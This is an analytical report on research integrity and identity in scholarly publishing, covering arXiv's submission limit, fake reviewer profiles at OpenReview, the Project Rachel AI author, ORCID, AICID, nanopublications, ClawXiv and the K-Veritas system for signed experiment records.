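Borrowing a name is much easier, and often legitimate. Posting fifteen papers a month takes eight submitters, which a large research group can supply. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects big collaborations to get round the limit by having different co-authors submit. A paper mill could do the same with its customers. Five people who had bought places on one paper could submit ten papers a month between them, provided that each had an endorsement. Mills may not have much use for arXiv, since many of their customers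 need papers in indexed journals. Still, the limit does less to stop a business that can use many people's names than a person who works alone under their own name.

### Honest authors who work fast

Someone who reaches the limit may be doing good work. Avasthi (2026) argues that a scientist with AI agents running analyses overnight can get from a question to a result in days instead of months, and that arXiv is now holding such people to the pace of its volunteers. Avasthi adds that if a small share of authors is causing the trouble, arXiv should restrict only those authors. Counting rejected papers toward the limit also gives people a reason to hold back unusual work that a moderator might turn down. Some of the thin papers that arXiv complains about could be useful, since another laboratory could build on a negative result or a small improvement to a method long before a full paper was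 ready.

The limit probably hinders most researchers very little. Avasthi gives the example of a laboratory with three papers to post after two years of work, but a second member can submit the third. A student with five single-author thesis chapters has no co-author to submit any of them and must spread them over three calendar months. The limit most hinders people who regularly produce more than two good papers a month alone. Such people used to be rare, but AI is likely to make them more common, so the limit will become harder to defend the longer it lasts. arXiv has given no criteria for lifting it.

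The case for the limit is that papers now take far less effort to produce, while a moderator still has to look at each one. Without a limit, a careful author who submits one paper a year has to wait behind someone who submits fifteen a month. A uniform rule is also more predictable than the old practice of letting each moderator decide when an author was submitting too much. arXiv could instead let authors submit more as their record of accepted papers grew. This would spare many of the people Avasthi has in mind, but it would also give others more reason to borrow or buy established authors' accounts.

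Avasthi would rather change how arXiv sorts papers. Authors would attach the records that real work produces, such as raw data, code, instrument output, earlier versions and a log of what the AI tools did. Papers with these records would go through quickly, and the others would wait for a closer look. Software would check whether the statistics can be recomputed from the data and whether the figures match it.

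These checks would catch careless papers and save moderators some work. They would be less useful against salami papers, which can have a genuine study behind them. Avasthi also argues that honest researchers produce such a trail as they work and can attach it easily, whereas faking a convincing one for many papers with no real work behind them would be much harder. That may be true of instrument output and long version histories, but an AI agent that can write a paper can also invent a table of data and write code that reproduces every number in the text. If such a trail earned faster treatment, people would have a reason to fake it. Faster treatment would be safer if it required records that an instrument or an independent computer had signed during the work, though many honest authors could not yet supply them.

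## Fake reviewers at OpenReview and an AI author with a scholarly profile

arXiv's submission limit works only if each account belongs to a different person, and a signature identifies an author only if the key is really theirs. Academic publishing has seldom checked either. A valid email address was often all that a researcher needed to take part, according to Biometric Update's *Safeguarding research integrity with digital identity verification*. Two recent cases show how much that check can miss. In one, dishonest researchers posed as colleagues in order to review their own papers. In the other, an AI author acquired a scholarly profile, a citation and an invitation to review.

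### The 94 fake reviewers

OpenReview is a nonprofit platform that handles peer review for more than 2,000 conferences and workshops, including most of the leading ones in AI. Some AI conferences receive tens of thousands of papers at a single deadline and must assign a similar number of reviewers within days. To find enough reviewers, organisers increasingly let researchers volunteer through online forms or recruit them from OpenReview profiles.

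*Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenReview's staff found 94 fake profiles in investigations in early 2024 and April 2025. The impostors were researchers who wanted good reviews for their own papers. They signed up under another researcher's name, with that person's employer and publications but an email address they controlled themselves. Conference organisers saw a suitable publication record and admitted them as reviewers.

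The impostor then tried to get assigned to review their own paper. Reviewers at these conferences bid on the papers they would like to review, and an algorithm assigns papers based on these bids and the reviewers' past work. An impostor could bid on their own paper or adjust the false profile to look like a good match for it. Some created several profiles to improve their chances, which is a small Sybil attack.

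All 94 profiles had a confirmed email address, meaning that somebody had clicked a link OpenReview sent there. Ninety-two of the addresses were at reputable universities, and the other two used the .edu domains of defunct institutions. Many universities let members and visitors create aliases, which are extra addresses that deliver to the same inbox. In many cases, the impostor had access to a university account and created an alias that resembled the name of somebody else there. OpenReview's message therefore went to the impostor, who confirmed the address.

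The check worked as designed. It showed that whoever signed up could read mail sent to that address, but not that they were the person named in the address. Comparing the address with the claimed employer would not have helped, because the alias was at the right university.

Shah and colleagues do not say how many papers benefited, so the damage is hard to judge. There may also be undetected impostors. Many conferences reuse their reviewer lists each year, so they could keep inviting an impostor indefinitely.

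### How to stop an impostor

The most promising of Shah and colleagues' remedies is to make volunteers prove that they wrote the papers they list. The platform would check that the volunteer's account or email address matches the one used to submit those papers. An impostor who copies a publication list from a website cannot log in as the papers' author. If the papers appeared elsewhere, the volunteer could log in through ORCID, a registry of researchers, and the platform could compare their ORCID identifier with the one on the papers.

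That works only if papers carry the identifiers, and many computer science papers do not. The ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, has since asked authors to create an ORCID iD and link it to their OpenReview profile (Post, 2026, *New ORCID iD based author representation*). The Anthology wanted to match papers to the right authors, but the link could also help expose impostors.

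Shah and colleagues propose that people with no earlier papers should need an established researcher to vouch for them, much as arXiv requires, and that those who vouch carelessly should face consequences. They also suggest looking harder at profiles created just before a deadline, merging duplicates, and comparing IP addresses. OpenReview has already adopted several of their recommendations. Shah and colleagues also ask universities to watch for email aliases in other people's names and to let outsiders confirm who owns an email address. These changes would fix the weakness the impostors used, but a great many universities would have to act.

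They are sceptical of simply requiring a university address. Many suitable reviewers don't have one, nobody keeps an agreed list of trustworthy domains, and nearly all the fake profiles would have passed.

Identity checks also cannot stop two researchers from agreeing to review each other's papers under their real names. Some conferences now assign papers partly at random, which makes it less likely that any dishonest reviewer, real or fake, gets the paper they want.

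### Project Rachel

The impostors at OpenReview used the reputations of existing researchers. In *Project Rachel*, Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2025) describe how they created a new scholarly identity for an AI author called Rachel So, an anagram of "e-scholar". They wanted to find out whether they could establish such an identity and whether academics would recognise it, and to provoke a debate about AI authorship.

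The team chose subjects in which errors would do little harm, mainly AI's effects on academic writing and publishing. At first, a script sent topics to ScholarQA, a tool that summarises research literature, and turned the output into formatted papers. Later they used an agent, built on the language model Claude 4.5, that searched a database of papers for references. The papers were about ten pages long, and the team says every reference in them exists.

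Journals and preprint servers do not accept AI authors, so the team put the papers on an ordinary web server. Google Scholar searches the web for files that look like academic papers, and it indexed the team's papers. The team also set up an author profile there.

Rachel So's first paper appeared on 11 March 2025. Monperrus and colleagues count 13 papers, although their list of titles, which runs to November, has 16. On 16 August the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* invited Rachel So to review, and the team declined. Ten days later, a bachelor's thesis from Luleå University of Technology in Sweden cited one of the papers. In November the AI search engine Perplexity ranked another as its top source on journals' policies towards AI-generated content. Monperrus and colleagues also cite one of Rachel So's papers as a source on publishers' rules.

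One citation by a student and one invitation to review are modest results, and no journal had refereed any of the papers. The invitation is more worrying because it suggests that a journal can choose a reviewer without finding out whether the person exists. It is unknown whether *PeerJ* would have noticed that Rachel So was not a real person if she had accepted.

The papers describe Rachel So as "an AI scientist", but the Google Scholar profile does not, so the disclosure was of little use to anyone who saw only the profile or a reference. Monperrus and colleagues think the student probably did not realise that So was an AI, and they chose not to tell the journal's editor. They had considered a name such as "Rachel AI-Generated", but feared that prejudice against AI would reduce the impact they were trying to measure.

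### What an ORCID iD establishes

ORCID is a nonprofit organisation that gives researchers a 16-digit identifier, the ORCID iD, so that databases can distinguish people with the same name. Vidal and Monperrus (2026) write in *AICID* that registration requires "human verification", through either an institutional login or a confirmed email address. The 94 fake profiles show that a confirmed address proves little, and ORCID itself describes a weaker check. It asks for a given name, an email address and a password. It does not collect passport or national identity numbers, and users must confirm their email address only if they want to edit the record by hand. Each address can belong to only one iD, but somebody with two addresses could register twice.

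ORCID's *Terms and Conditions of Use* forbid people to misrepresent their identity or register for anyone else. They also state that ORCID has no obligation to enforce these rules and does not promise that users will be safe from identity theft. Anyone can report a false record. If the help desk cannot settle the matter, the holder has 30 days to respond, after which ORCID disables the record and marks it as disputed.

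ORCID has chosen not to check government documents. In a 2024 presentation, *How PIDs Demonstrate Identity*, ORCID staff members Shillum, Petro and Demeranville argue that such checks are intrusive, hard to apply consistently across countries, and useful for suing a researcher "but not for much else". They prefer that researchers show who they are through a track record that other organisations have confirmed. This still seems to be the policy. In *Mid 2026 ORCID update*, Minihan (2026) lists more confirmed entries and better spam detection and bot control among the year's goals, but no check of personal identity.

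ORCID calls the confirmed entries trust markers. With the researcher's permission, a university can add a job, a funder a grant, and a publisher a paper or a completed review. The record shows the source of each entry, and its summary separates trust markers from entries researchers add themselves. In 2024, 44 per cent of active records had at least one trust marker. ORCID leaves readers to judge the data, and advises editors that an empty summary does not indicate wrongdoing but may warrant further checks.

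Some ORCID trust markers are much stronger than others. A university that adds a job to a record presumably knows whom it employs. But ORCID also counts a confirmed university email domain, reasoning that anyone who can read mail there must have some association with the institution. Many of the OpenReview impostors probably had such an association and could have earned the same marker under somebody else's name.

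A trust marker on a paper can also be weak. DataCite's *Why don’t my works have a trust marker in ORCID* explains that a work gets one automatically if the author has turned on automatic updates and the author's ORCID iD is in the metadata of a DOI registered with DataCite, a DOI agency. Zenodo, a repository where people upload their own files, gets its DOIs from DataCite. Authors therefore seem able to get trust markers by uploading unreviewed papers there.

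| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An iD typed into a form | The submitter knows the number | Whether its holder knows about the paper |
| An iD whose holder logged in | The submitter can access that record | Whether the name is real, and whether they have other records |
| A confirmed university email domain | The holder could read mail at that university | Whether the name on the record is theirs |
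| A job added by a university | The university connects that job with the record | Whether the holder did the work in a particular paper |
| A paper added through its DOI | The paper's metadata include the iD | Whether anyone reviewed it, and who wrote it |

The first row matters because some journals collect iDs without asking each author to log in, so a paper can carry the wrong person's iD, as *Measuring Research Information Citizenship Across ORCID Practice* warns.

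An iD on its own is a poor guide to whether a paper is genuine. *Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg’s Archives of Pharmacology* found that 58.3 per cent of the fakes had at least one author with an iD, compared with 62.2 per cent of the reference papers, though the sample apparently included only about a dozen fakes. A missing iD is also a poor warning sign, because only about four in ten author entries on works published since 2023 include an iD, according to OpenAlex, an open index of research.

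### An identifier for AI authors

Vidal and Monperrus, two of the three researchers behind Project Rachel, propose a separate identifier for AI authors, the AI Contributor Identifier or AICID. They have built an early prototype and would like a nonprofit organisation to run the full system. They set five requirements:

1. Each AICID must link to the ORCID iD of at least one human operator, who logs in to ORCID to create it and is accountable for what the AI publishes.
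2. Each AICID must identify one AI author and last over time. The operator decides whether an AI with a new underlying model is still the same author.
3. The record must give the model's name and version, the operator and the date of creation.
4. Publishers must be able to put the identifier in a paper's metadata, so that databases can label or filter AI-written work automatically.
5. The registry must be public, and both people and programs must be able to search it.

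AICID would have suited Project Rachel, whose team was willing to disclose the AI. An identifier in the Google Scholar profile could have alerted the student and the editor. If a paper had contained fabricated data, a journal could have followed the identifier's link to a person.

An operator who wants to hide the AI can invent a human author, open an email account, register an ORCID iD and submit the paper without an AICID. The journal's software then has no AICID to look up and treats the author as human. Operators would still have to choose to register for an AICID, although Vidal and Monperrus argue that machine-readable disclosure would not depend on authors' voluntary compliance. Operators would have good reason not to register, since one suggested use of AICID is to let journals reject AI-written manuscripts on arrival.

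Undeclared AI authors already seem to be common. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that language models asked to invent experts tend to reuse the same few names. Some versions of Claude often produced Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. The researchers then searched Zenodo for papers from two sham journals and found 1,655 records that they attribute to invented authors. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent, with 77. The uploader had given publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but DataCite's independent timestamps show that 99 per cent of the DOIs dated from March and April 2026. Zenodo had given every record a real DOI despite the false dates.

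Brzozowski and Chung also describe a profile on ResearchGate, a social network for academics, with a confirmed institutional email address. It listed 35 papers on subjects ranging from oil refineries to farming advice. The papers had no citations, and their co-authors included several names that the models often generate. Brzozowski and Chung regard the profile as a front for a synthetic research group, though they cannot rule out that some of the names they flagged belong to real people.

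Even a declared AICID might not lead to a responsible human. An operator could register a second ORCID iD under a false name and link the AI to it. If the AI's papers turned out to be fraudulent, a journal that followed the link would find only an invented name and an email address. AICID could require employers to confirm operators' jobs, but that would exclude people who work independently.

AICID would be most useful where operators gain something by declaring an AI author. Vidal and Monperrus suggest that aiXiv, a preprint server for AI-generated research, could require an AICID for submission. Journals that accept only human authors would need a better way to check that authors are human. Monperrus and colleagues had earlier proposed that ORCID reserve its iDs for people and strengthen its authentication. An operator would then have to persuade a real person to lend their name. That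 is harder than inventing a name, but the trade in authorship shows that it can be done.

### From a key to an accountable person

If OpenReview had given each reviewer a private key after confirming their email address and required them to sign their reviews, the impostors behind the 94 profiles would still have received keys, and their signatures would have been valid. The signatures would have tied each review to a key, but tying that key to one accountable person is a separate task.

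Keys could still have made impersonation harder. If researchers signed their papers, OpenReview could ask a new reviewer to sign a random message with the key that signed the papers they list. An impostor who copied that list would not have the key. This is a cryptographic version of Shah and colleagues' proposal to link reviewers to their earlier papers, and it doesn't require legal names. It would not exclude Rachel So, whose operators could have signed all the papers with one key and used it again to accept the invitation from *PeerJ*.

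Somebody has to check who holds a key before it can be connected with a real name. A university could do this when it hires people, if it issues the certificates itself and does not let staff choose the name on them, as they can with an email alias. It could also limit each employee to one key, but it would not know about keys the same person had obtained elsewhere. Proof-of-personhood schemes address that problem by trying to give each human exactly one credential.

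For the person to be accountable, somebody must also be able to penalise them. OpenReview's impostors risk a ban on publishing or a report to their employer, but only if investigators can work out who they are. Shillum and colleagues therefore seem too quick to dismiss government documents as useful mainly for lawsuits. Their concern about privacy is reasonable. One compromise would be for a trusted organisation to check the document, publish only that it had done so, and reveal the name if an investigation found fraud.

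A journal that required papers to be signed with a key certified as belonging to a person could hold the signer responsible for a paper written entirely by an undeclared AI, but it could not tell from the signature that an AI had written it.

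## Nanopublications and ClawXiv, archives that name records by their hash

A signature on a paper is of little use once the publisher has replaced the file and nobody has kept the original. Nanopublications and ClawXiv guard against this by naming each record after its hash, so that many servers can hold copies and readers can check whichever copy they get. A nanopublication is a tiny record, usually of a single claim. ClawXiv, which Kornai proposes for work that people and AI systems write together, handles whole papers.

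### A claim in three parts

Kuhn et al. (2016), in *Decentralized provenance-aware publishing with nanopublications*, give a simple example of the format:

| Part | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | The claim | Mosquitoes transmit malaria |
| Provenance | Where the claim came from | A named publication |
| Publication information | Who made the record, and when | An ORCID iD and a date in July 2014 |

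All three parts are in RDF, a standard format for facts that computers can read. A program can therefore collect every claim about malaria without interpreting prose.

Software names the record by sorting the record's statements into a standard order, computing a hash and putting it at the end of the record's web address. Two copies with the same statements get the same hash even if different programs saved them, which avoids the problem of re-saved PDFs. The addresses of any nanopublications the record cites also contain hashes, so a reader can check the whole chain.

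Each server keeps a numbered list of its records. At regular intervals it contacts the other known servers, downloads any records they have added since the last check, and recomputes each record's hash. It ignores any record whose hash does not match its name, so a server that altered a record could not pass it on under the old name.

Researchers can also cite an exact selection of data. Someone who uses 1,000 entries from each of three huge databases would normally have to republish all 3,000, and readers would have to trust the copy. With nanopublications, the researcher instead publishes an index, another nanopublication that lists the chosen records by address. Each index can list up to 1,000 records, and longer selections use several linked indexes.

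Kuhn et al. tested the design by loading more than five million records onto three servers in Zurich, New Haven and Ottawa. After 13 hours and 21 minutes, all three servers had every record. The researchers also downloaded a set of about 98,000 records 40 times. In half of these runs, they made about 1% of reads either change a byte or fail after a delay. All 40 downloads were identical, because the software detected each damaged record and fetched it again. The runs with these errors took a little over twice as long.

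Kuhn et al. call the system trustworthy only in the narrow technical sense that readers can confirm they have received the record they chose. Readers must still judge the record's value for themselves.

### The network in 2026

The original network survives as an archive of around 11 million records, most of them unsigned, according to Nanopub Registry's *How many nanopublications have been published?* (2026). Its successor accepts only signed records and is much smaller. *A Robust Decentralized Infrastructure for Trust-Aware Open Knowledge Sharing* (2026) reports that it held 79,672 records from 616 people and programs on 4 May 2026. One bot had signed about 41 per cent of the records that could be matched to known keys, and the ten most active signers about 87 per cent. On 19 August, a Nanopub Registry server at the University of Vienna held 87,631 records from 694 signers. arXiv now receives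 about that many papers in two months, and a nanopublication usually contains only one claim.

The format has some regular users. Pensoft's *FAIRer knowledge with AI-friendly nanopublications at Biodiversity Data Journal* describes how the publisher offers nanopublications to authors in biodiversity research. Knowledge Pixels, the company that develops the network's software, also provides an add-on for AI agents.

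Nanopub Registry's *What measures have been taken towards long-term stability of the nanopublication identifiers?* (2026) argues that no single party can lose or withhold a record, because several independent servers hold full copies. That protection depends on the number of servers. The 2016 network ran on ten machines in eight countries. In January 2026, Nanopub Monitor's *21 nanopub services running on approximately 6 distinct servers* listed only three registries for the new network, in Germany, France and Finland. A server in Vienna has since joined, but the records still seem to depend on a few operators.

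### A paper's path through ClawXiv

Kornai's starting point is that research done with a chatbot leaves a mess. The text, references and figures are scattered over a folder, and the conversation that produced them can vanish with a change of account. ClawXiv takes the paper through four stages:

1. The seed is the original folder, with its drafts, notes and links to conversations.
2. The project is a tidy version of that folder, in which the authors go on working. Each figure has a small companion file that gives its hash, source, licence and the person who added it.
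3. The bundle is a signed snapshot that nobody can change without changing its identifier.
4. The published artifact is a bundle that the author has put online. Kornai keeps publication as a separate command because it is irreversible.

The bundle includes a manifest that lists every file with its location, size, type and hash. It also lists the authors' public keys and the software that turns the source files into a PDF. The author signs the manifest, which indirectly protects every file it lists. If somebody changes a data file and updates its hash in the manifest to match, the signature will no longer be valid.

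Much of ClawXiv was still a plan when Kornai described it in May 2026:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Turning a seed into a project | Built |
| Making, signing and checking bundles | Built |
| Publishing to GitHub and to IPFS, a network that finds files by their hash | Built |
| Adding figures | Built, but most photographs are blocked |
| Layered signatures and sessions between two AI systems | Designed, partly built |
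| Transparency logs, a shared index and anti-spam rules | Planned |

ClawXiv is meant to compare images with a list of known child abuse material, but Kornai has not yet obtained access to one. Until then, the software refuses every photographic image above a small size, which is a serious limitation. It accepts charts and diagrams, which may be enough for a mathematics paper, but a biologist could not add an ordinary microscope picture.

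There is also little evidence of use. Kornai's example of a published bundle is an earlier version of the ClawXiv paper itself.

### Why a human signature means approval

GPT-5.2 Thinking wrote the first draft of the ClawXiv paper, and other AI models revised it. Kornai set the direction and made the final editorial decisions. Kornai's signature on the bundle would be misleading if it meant "I wrote this". Kornai argues that when a person makes only minor corrections to a substantial AI draft, their signature shows that they reviewed the text and agreed to release it.

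Layered signatures would let readers see the difference. Layer 0 is the AI's draft, stored with the model's name, the time and an identifier for the conversation. Each later layer contains only a person's changes to the layer before. The person signs three things joined together:

signed content of layer n = SHA-256(layer n − 1) ‖ changes ‖ time

If the AI draft says that a treatment failed in patients over 65 and an editor changes the age to 60, layer 1 contains that change and the editor's signature. Nobody can alter the draft to make it look as if the AI wrote 60, because the draft's hash would no longer match the one the editor signed. The author who releases the paper then signs the whole stack to approve the current text and confirm that the layers record its history accurately. A co-author who signed layer 1 has not endorsed the changes in layer 2.

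The layers are reliable only if the person who sets them up is honest. Someone could rewrite an AI's draft before storing it as layer 0, or present a chatbot's text as their own edit. Kornai also points out that when a person lightly rewords an AI's paragraph, the software records a human change, although the ideas are still the AI's. An author can explain this in a note, but a signature can't ensure that they do.

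### Why AI co-authors do not keep their own keys

A signing key works as an identity only if the same signer can keep using it and nobody else can. Current AI systems cannot reliably keep control of a key between sessions, so somebody else has to store it and can then sign in the AI's name. ClawXiv at first had the human operator hold the key, which was tied to the operator's hardware. Kornai has since abandoned that approach and no longer treats a key on somebody's computer as a model's identity.

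ClawXiv now uses throwaway keys. For each file, the AI signer generates a new key pair, signs the file's hash and discards the private key. The public key goes online beside the file, with a note giving the model's name, provider and version.

Discarding the private key after signing means no one can steal it later, but the signature proves very little. Anyone can write a famous model's name in the note. Someone who alters the file can also sign the new version with another throwaway key, and readers will have no earlier key to compare it with. Readers therefore have to rely on the bundle's identifier and the human author's signature for protection against changes. Kornai describes the AI's signature as a best-effort attestation. The company that runs the model could provide stronger evidence by signing each output with a company key.

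Bots on the nanopublication network have lasting keys and publish under their own identities, as Nanopub Registry's *How do users authenticate in the nanopublication system?* (2026) explains. The busiest bot had signed 30,089 records by May. But each bot runs on somebody's computer, and that person can normally copy the key or tell the bot what to sign. The key identifies an account, much as ClawXiv's old design did. An AI agent with permanent storage could also keep a key without having sole control of it.

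Kornai sets two further conditions for full AI authorship. The AI must have an identity that lasts across sessions and platforms, and it must be able to answer for claims it signed earlier. In the meantime, the human operator is accountable.

### Packaging the work and logging it

ClawXiv has its own bundle format, but researchers can also use an existing standard, RO-Crate, which adds a metadata file to a folder of research materials. The file lists the contents and describes how they are connected, such as which script produced which table. Other software can read this description without any other information about the project.

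*AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) uses RO-Crate in packages that record a session with an AI research tool. In one test, the team ran a packaged script offline on its saved input and reproduced two tables byte for byte. In another, a package contained the evidence to answer seven questions about a session, such as which version somebody had reviewed, but so did an ordinary folder with good documentation. A standard package is probably more useful to software than to a patient human reader.

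Packages can also record how authors used a language model. In *Inspectable AI for Science*, Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026) had a small model turn their reading notes into a draft literature review. They packaged the prompts, outputs and settings with RO-Crate, and added a hash of the notes. Keeping the outputs matters because the same model may produce different text on a second run.

Binkyte and colleagues replaced the full transcripts with hashes because the transcripts would have revealed manuscript text and undermined double-blind review. Reviewers cannot recover the text from a hash, but if the authors later release the transcripts, anyone can check that they have not changed since review. The hashes cannot show that the set is complete, since an author could leave out the session in which the model wrote the conclusions. Binkyte and colleagues offer the method as a demonstration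 and have not tested how well it works in practice.

An author who wants an independent date for a package can register it in a transparency log under SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), the standard by Birkholz and colleagues. Registering only the package's hash keeps the contents private. The log records the time and issues a receipt that readers can check offline. To avoid depending on one log operator, the author can register the same statement with several and attach all the receipts. Operators must also log their admission rules so that auditors can check whether they followed them.

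As Tiltack and colleagues note, SCITT does not determine whether the evidence for a claim is sufficient.

### Edits, copies, priority and invented data

These archives are good at exposing silent edits. A publisher can still release a changed version, but it will have a new identifier, and other servers can keep supplying the old one. Readers who check the hash can also detect altered copies. Both protections fail if people cite only a title or an ordinary web link, because readers then have no hash to compare with the file.

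Disputes over who was first are harder to settle. The person who makes a nanopublication supplies its creation date, and the invented papers on Zenodo showed how easily an uploader can give a false one. A receipt from a log is better evidence. Suppose a referee steals a result from a manuscript and registers it on Tuesday. If the author registered the manuscript's hash on Monday, before submitting it, the receipts show that the author had the result earlier; otherwise, only the referee has a receipt.

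Neither system prevents people from publishing invented data. Whoever fabricated the clinical trial could publish a nanopublication saying that the treatment works and cite the fraudulent paper as its provenance. ClawXiv would also accept the made-up table, since Kornai deliberately leaves scientific quality to authors and readers.

Nanopublications could even help a false claim to spread, because programs can collect the claims without opening the papers behind them.

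### Lost keys and corrections

An author who finds an error in a nanopublication can publish a retraction or a corrected version that replaces it. Nanopub Registry's *If I find an error in a nanopublication* explains that a retraction counts only if the same identity signs it. Others can publish an objection but cannot withdraw the record.

This rule stops strangers from retracting work they dislike, but it also makes it harder for owners who lose a key to retract their own records. Users can link several keys to one identity, so a replacement key should work in principle, but the Python library nanopub compares the keys themselves and blocks the retraction of a record signed with a different key unless the user overrides the check. A stolen key is worse, since the thief can retract the owner's records as well as publish new ones.

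Retractions also have to reach readers. The original record cannot mention its own retraction, because adding the notice would change its hash. Scherbakov (2025), in *How to automatically find out whether a nanopublication is retracted?*, described downloading a record that the website correctly marked as retracted and finding no mention of the retraction in the file. The library's function for looking up retractions did not work either. A program that checks only the hash would correctly accept the withdrawn claim as authentic but miss the retraction. It has to query an up-to-date server to find out whether the claim still stands.

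### Deletion and the cost of storage

Permanence is dangerous when a record contains something that should never have been public, such as a patient's name. Nanopublication registries can delete their own copies when the law requires it, according to *A Robust Decentralized Infrastructure for Trust-Aware Open Knowledge Sharing*, but one registry cannot delete another's copies. Kornai likewise says that ClawXiv cannot guarantee deletion once a bundle has spread widely.

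It is safer to keep sensitive data in a controlled database and publish only its hash. Even then, someone could recover the data from the hash if the data is easy to guess. If a hospital published the hash of a seven-digit patient number, a computer could try all ten million possibilities in seconds. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this, as long as the hospital keeps the random number secret. If the hospital later deletes the data and the random number, the hash that remains online is practically useless for recovering the patient's details.

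Nanopublications are small. The five million in Kuhn et al.'s test took up 15.6 gigabytes, about three kilobytes each. Operators of open registries pay for the servers and limit how much each account can publish. The network's developers expect institutions with larger needs to run their own servers or pay someone else to.

Papers with images and raw data need far more space. Kornai's main choice for storing bundles is Swarm, a network whose members are paid in a cryptocurrency to keep files. The author pays in advance, for two years by default. Anyone who knows the bundle's hash can extend the period, so a library could take over the payments when the author stops. If nobody keeps paying, the signed bundle could disappear from Swarm, though the paper may survive on arXiv.

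## K-Veritas and signed records of experiment runs

ClawXiv stores a paper's numbers without any evidence of how the author obtained them. When an experiment runs on a computer, a program can collect some of that evidence by monitoring the run. K-Veritas, built by two researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology, is one such program. Keita and Homan (2026) describe how it works in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* and argue that conferences should eventually require a signed record for every paper that reports experiments.

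### What checklists, code and logs leave open

Suppose a paper reports 94.7 per cent accuracy for a new language model. The authors have ticked every box on the conference's reproducibility checklist, but anyone who made up the figure could tick the same boxes. Volunteers have confirmed that their shared code runs, which shows that it can produce results but not that it produced this one. The authors also offer the logs from their training software, which they could have edited. If they registered a plan in advance, readers know what they meant to do but still cannot tie the reported figure to a run.

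Reviewers rarely have time to rerun the work, and often they could not. Keita and Homan cite a study of nearly 750 machine learning papers from security conferences. Only 40 per cent came with code or data, and 44 per cent of those packages ran, so about 18 per cent of the papers had a working package. Reviewers cannot spot invented results by eye either. Keita and Homan print two plausible tables, ask the reader to pick the real one, and then reveal that both are fake.

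### How K-Veritas records a run

The author types the usual command with a prefix:

```
kveritas run --seal -- python train.py
```

K-Veritas then works in six steps:

1. It hashes the source files and starts the author's program.
2. While the program runs, K-Veritas copies everything it prints and picks out results such as accuracy. It also samples the use of the processor, memory, disk and GPU, the chip that does most of the work in AI training.
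3. When the program ends, K-Veritas hashes the source files again to see whether any have changed.
4. It puts the hashes, results and hardware samples into one record and computes a single SHA-256 hash of the whole.
5. It sends only that hash to an outside service, which signs it with a private key that the author never holds.
6. It produces a signed PDF report and an archive of the source files. Anyone can check the report on a website without an account.

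Keita and Homan call their goal experiment nonrepudiation, meaning that authors cannot later alter or deny what their computation produced. They list six properties that any system for this purpose must have:

- Passivity: the observer must not change the computation.
- Data blindness: the observer must never have access to the dataset, though it may record the dataset's size.
- Execution-binding: the record must link the results to a particular run, with hardware activity that fits the claim.
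- Tamper-evidence: any change to the record must make the signature invalid.
- Author-key separation: somebody with no stake in the paper must hold the signing key.
- Independent verifiability: anyone must be able to check the record without trusting the author.

K-Veritas does not seem to follow the second rule strictly, because it includes hashes of data files and a program has to read a file to hash it. The data itself never leaves the author's computer.

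Keita and Homan also put the guarantee in mathematical form. If R is the record that the observer made, then:

probability that a different record passes the check ≤ probability of a forged signature + probability of a hash collision

Both terms on the right are practically zero. But the formula applies to R only after the observer has made it, and the observer runs on the author's computer. The service receives only a hash, so it cannot check whether the record is accurate. An author who modified K-Veritas to hash an invented record might get a genuine signature for it, unless the service could detect the modification.

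### The Llama 2 record

One published record covers an independent reproduction of llama2.c, a public project for training small versions of the language model Llama 2. The model had 15 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories.

| Item | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| Date and duration | 8 October 2026, 2 hours 23 minutes |
| Runs | 1, which the author kept |
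| Main result | Validation loss of 1.1907 at step 14,000 |
| Random seed | 1337 |
| Source files | 66, none changed during the run |
| Processor time | 8,580 seconds |
| Peak GPU use | 99% |
| Hardware samples | 7,200 |
| Coherence score | 0.50, rated "coherent" |
| Withheld files | 50 data files, with their hashes included |

Validation loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A reader can check the signature, open the archive and find the code that printed 1.1907. The hardware figures are plausible because the processor time equals the length of the run, as it would if one core had worked throughout, and GPU use peaked near 100%. The coherence score measures whether the hardware readings rise and fall together, as they should if they come from one computation. Keita and Homan treat it as one signal among many, and it is hard to know how much weight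 to give it.

Another record has a valid signature but offers little evidence that the evaluation it covers was actually run. The evaluation took 1.8 seconds and yielded eight hardware samples, with no measurable processor or GPU use, and the report rates the hardware evidence as too limited to judge. A two-line script that printed the same results would have left much the same trace, so a reader would have to study the code to tell the difference. The public registry held only 43 records when Keita and Homan wrote, too few to show how well K-Veritas works against deliberate deception.

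### Which attacks it stops

Keita and Homan are frank about the limits of a system that consists only of software.

| Attack | Effect of K-Veritas |
|---|---|
| Changing numbers in the paper | Stopped, if somebody compares the paper with the record |
| Editing the logs after the run | Stopped, because the signature no longer matches |
| Hiding unfavourable runs | Harder, but runs made without K-Veritas stay hidden |
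| Faking the training | Harder, because a crude fake uses too little computing power |
| Tampering with the operating system | Not stopped |
| Faking the hardware | Not stopped |
| Stealing the service's signing key | Not stopped |

K-Veritas can receive false readings from a modified operating system, or from a virtual machine or malicious firmware that misreports the hardware. Keita and Homan propose guarding against theft of the signing key with regular key changes, independent audits and several separate signing services.

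They argue mainly that K-Veritas would make results harder to fabricate. At present an author can fabricate a result with a text editor. With K-Veritas, the author would have to run a real computation or break into the core of the operating system. They add that somebody who runs a heavy computation to fake a result does most of the work of real research.

That seems too optimistic. An author could train a mediocre model and add three points to its accuracy just before the program prints it. The hardware readings would look right because the training was real. A reader might find the extra line in the source archive, but authors can withhold files and include only their hashes. The computing is also cheap. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, rented a more powerful GPU than the one in the Llama 2 record for $0.89 an hour. At that price, a fake run of the same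 length would cost about $2, a small expense for a paper mill that can sell five author places for $3,000. K-Veritas is more likely to deter a researcher tempted to improve a number at the last minute.

### Hiding the runs that went badly

An author can also mislead readers with results that are all real. Suppose a method's score varies with the random seed, with a mean of 90 per cent and a standard deviation of half a point. The best of 20 runs will score about 90.9 per cent on average. If the author reports only that run, the method will look almost a point better than it is.

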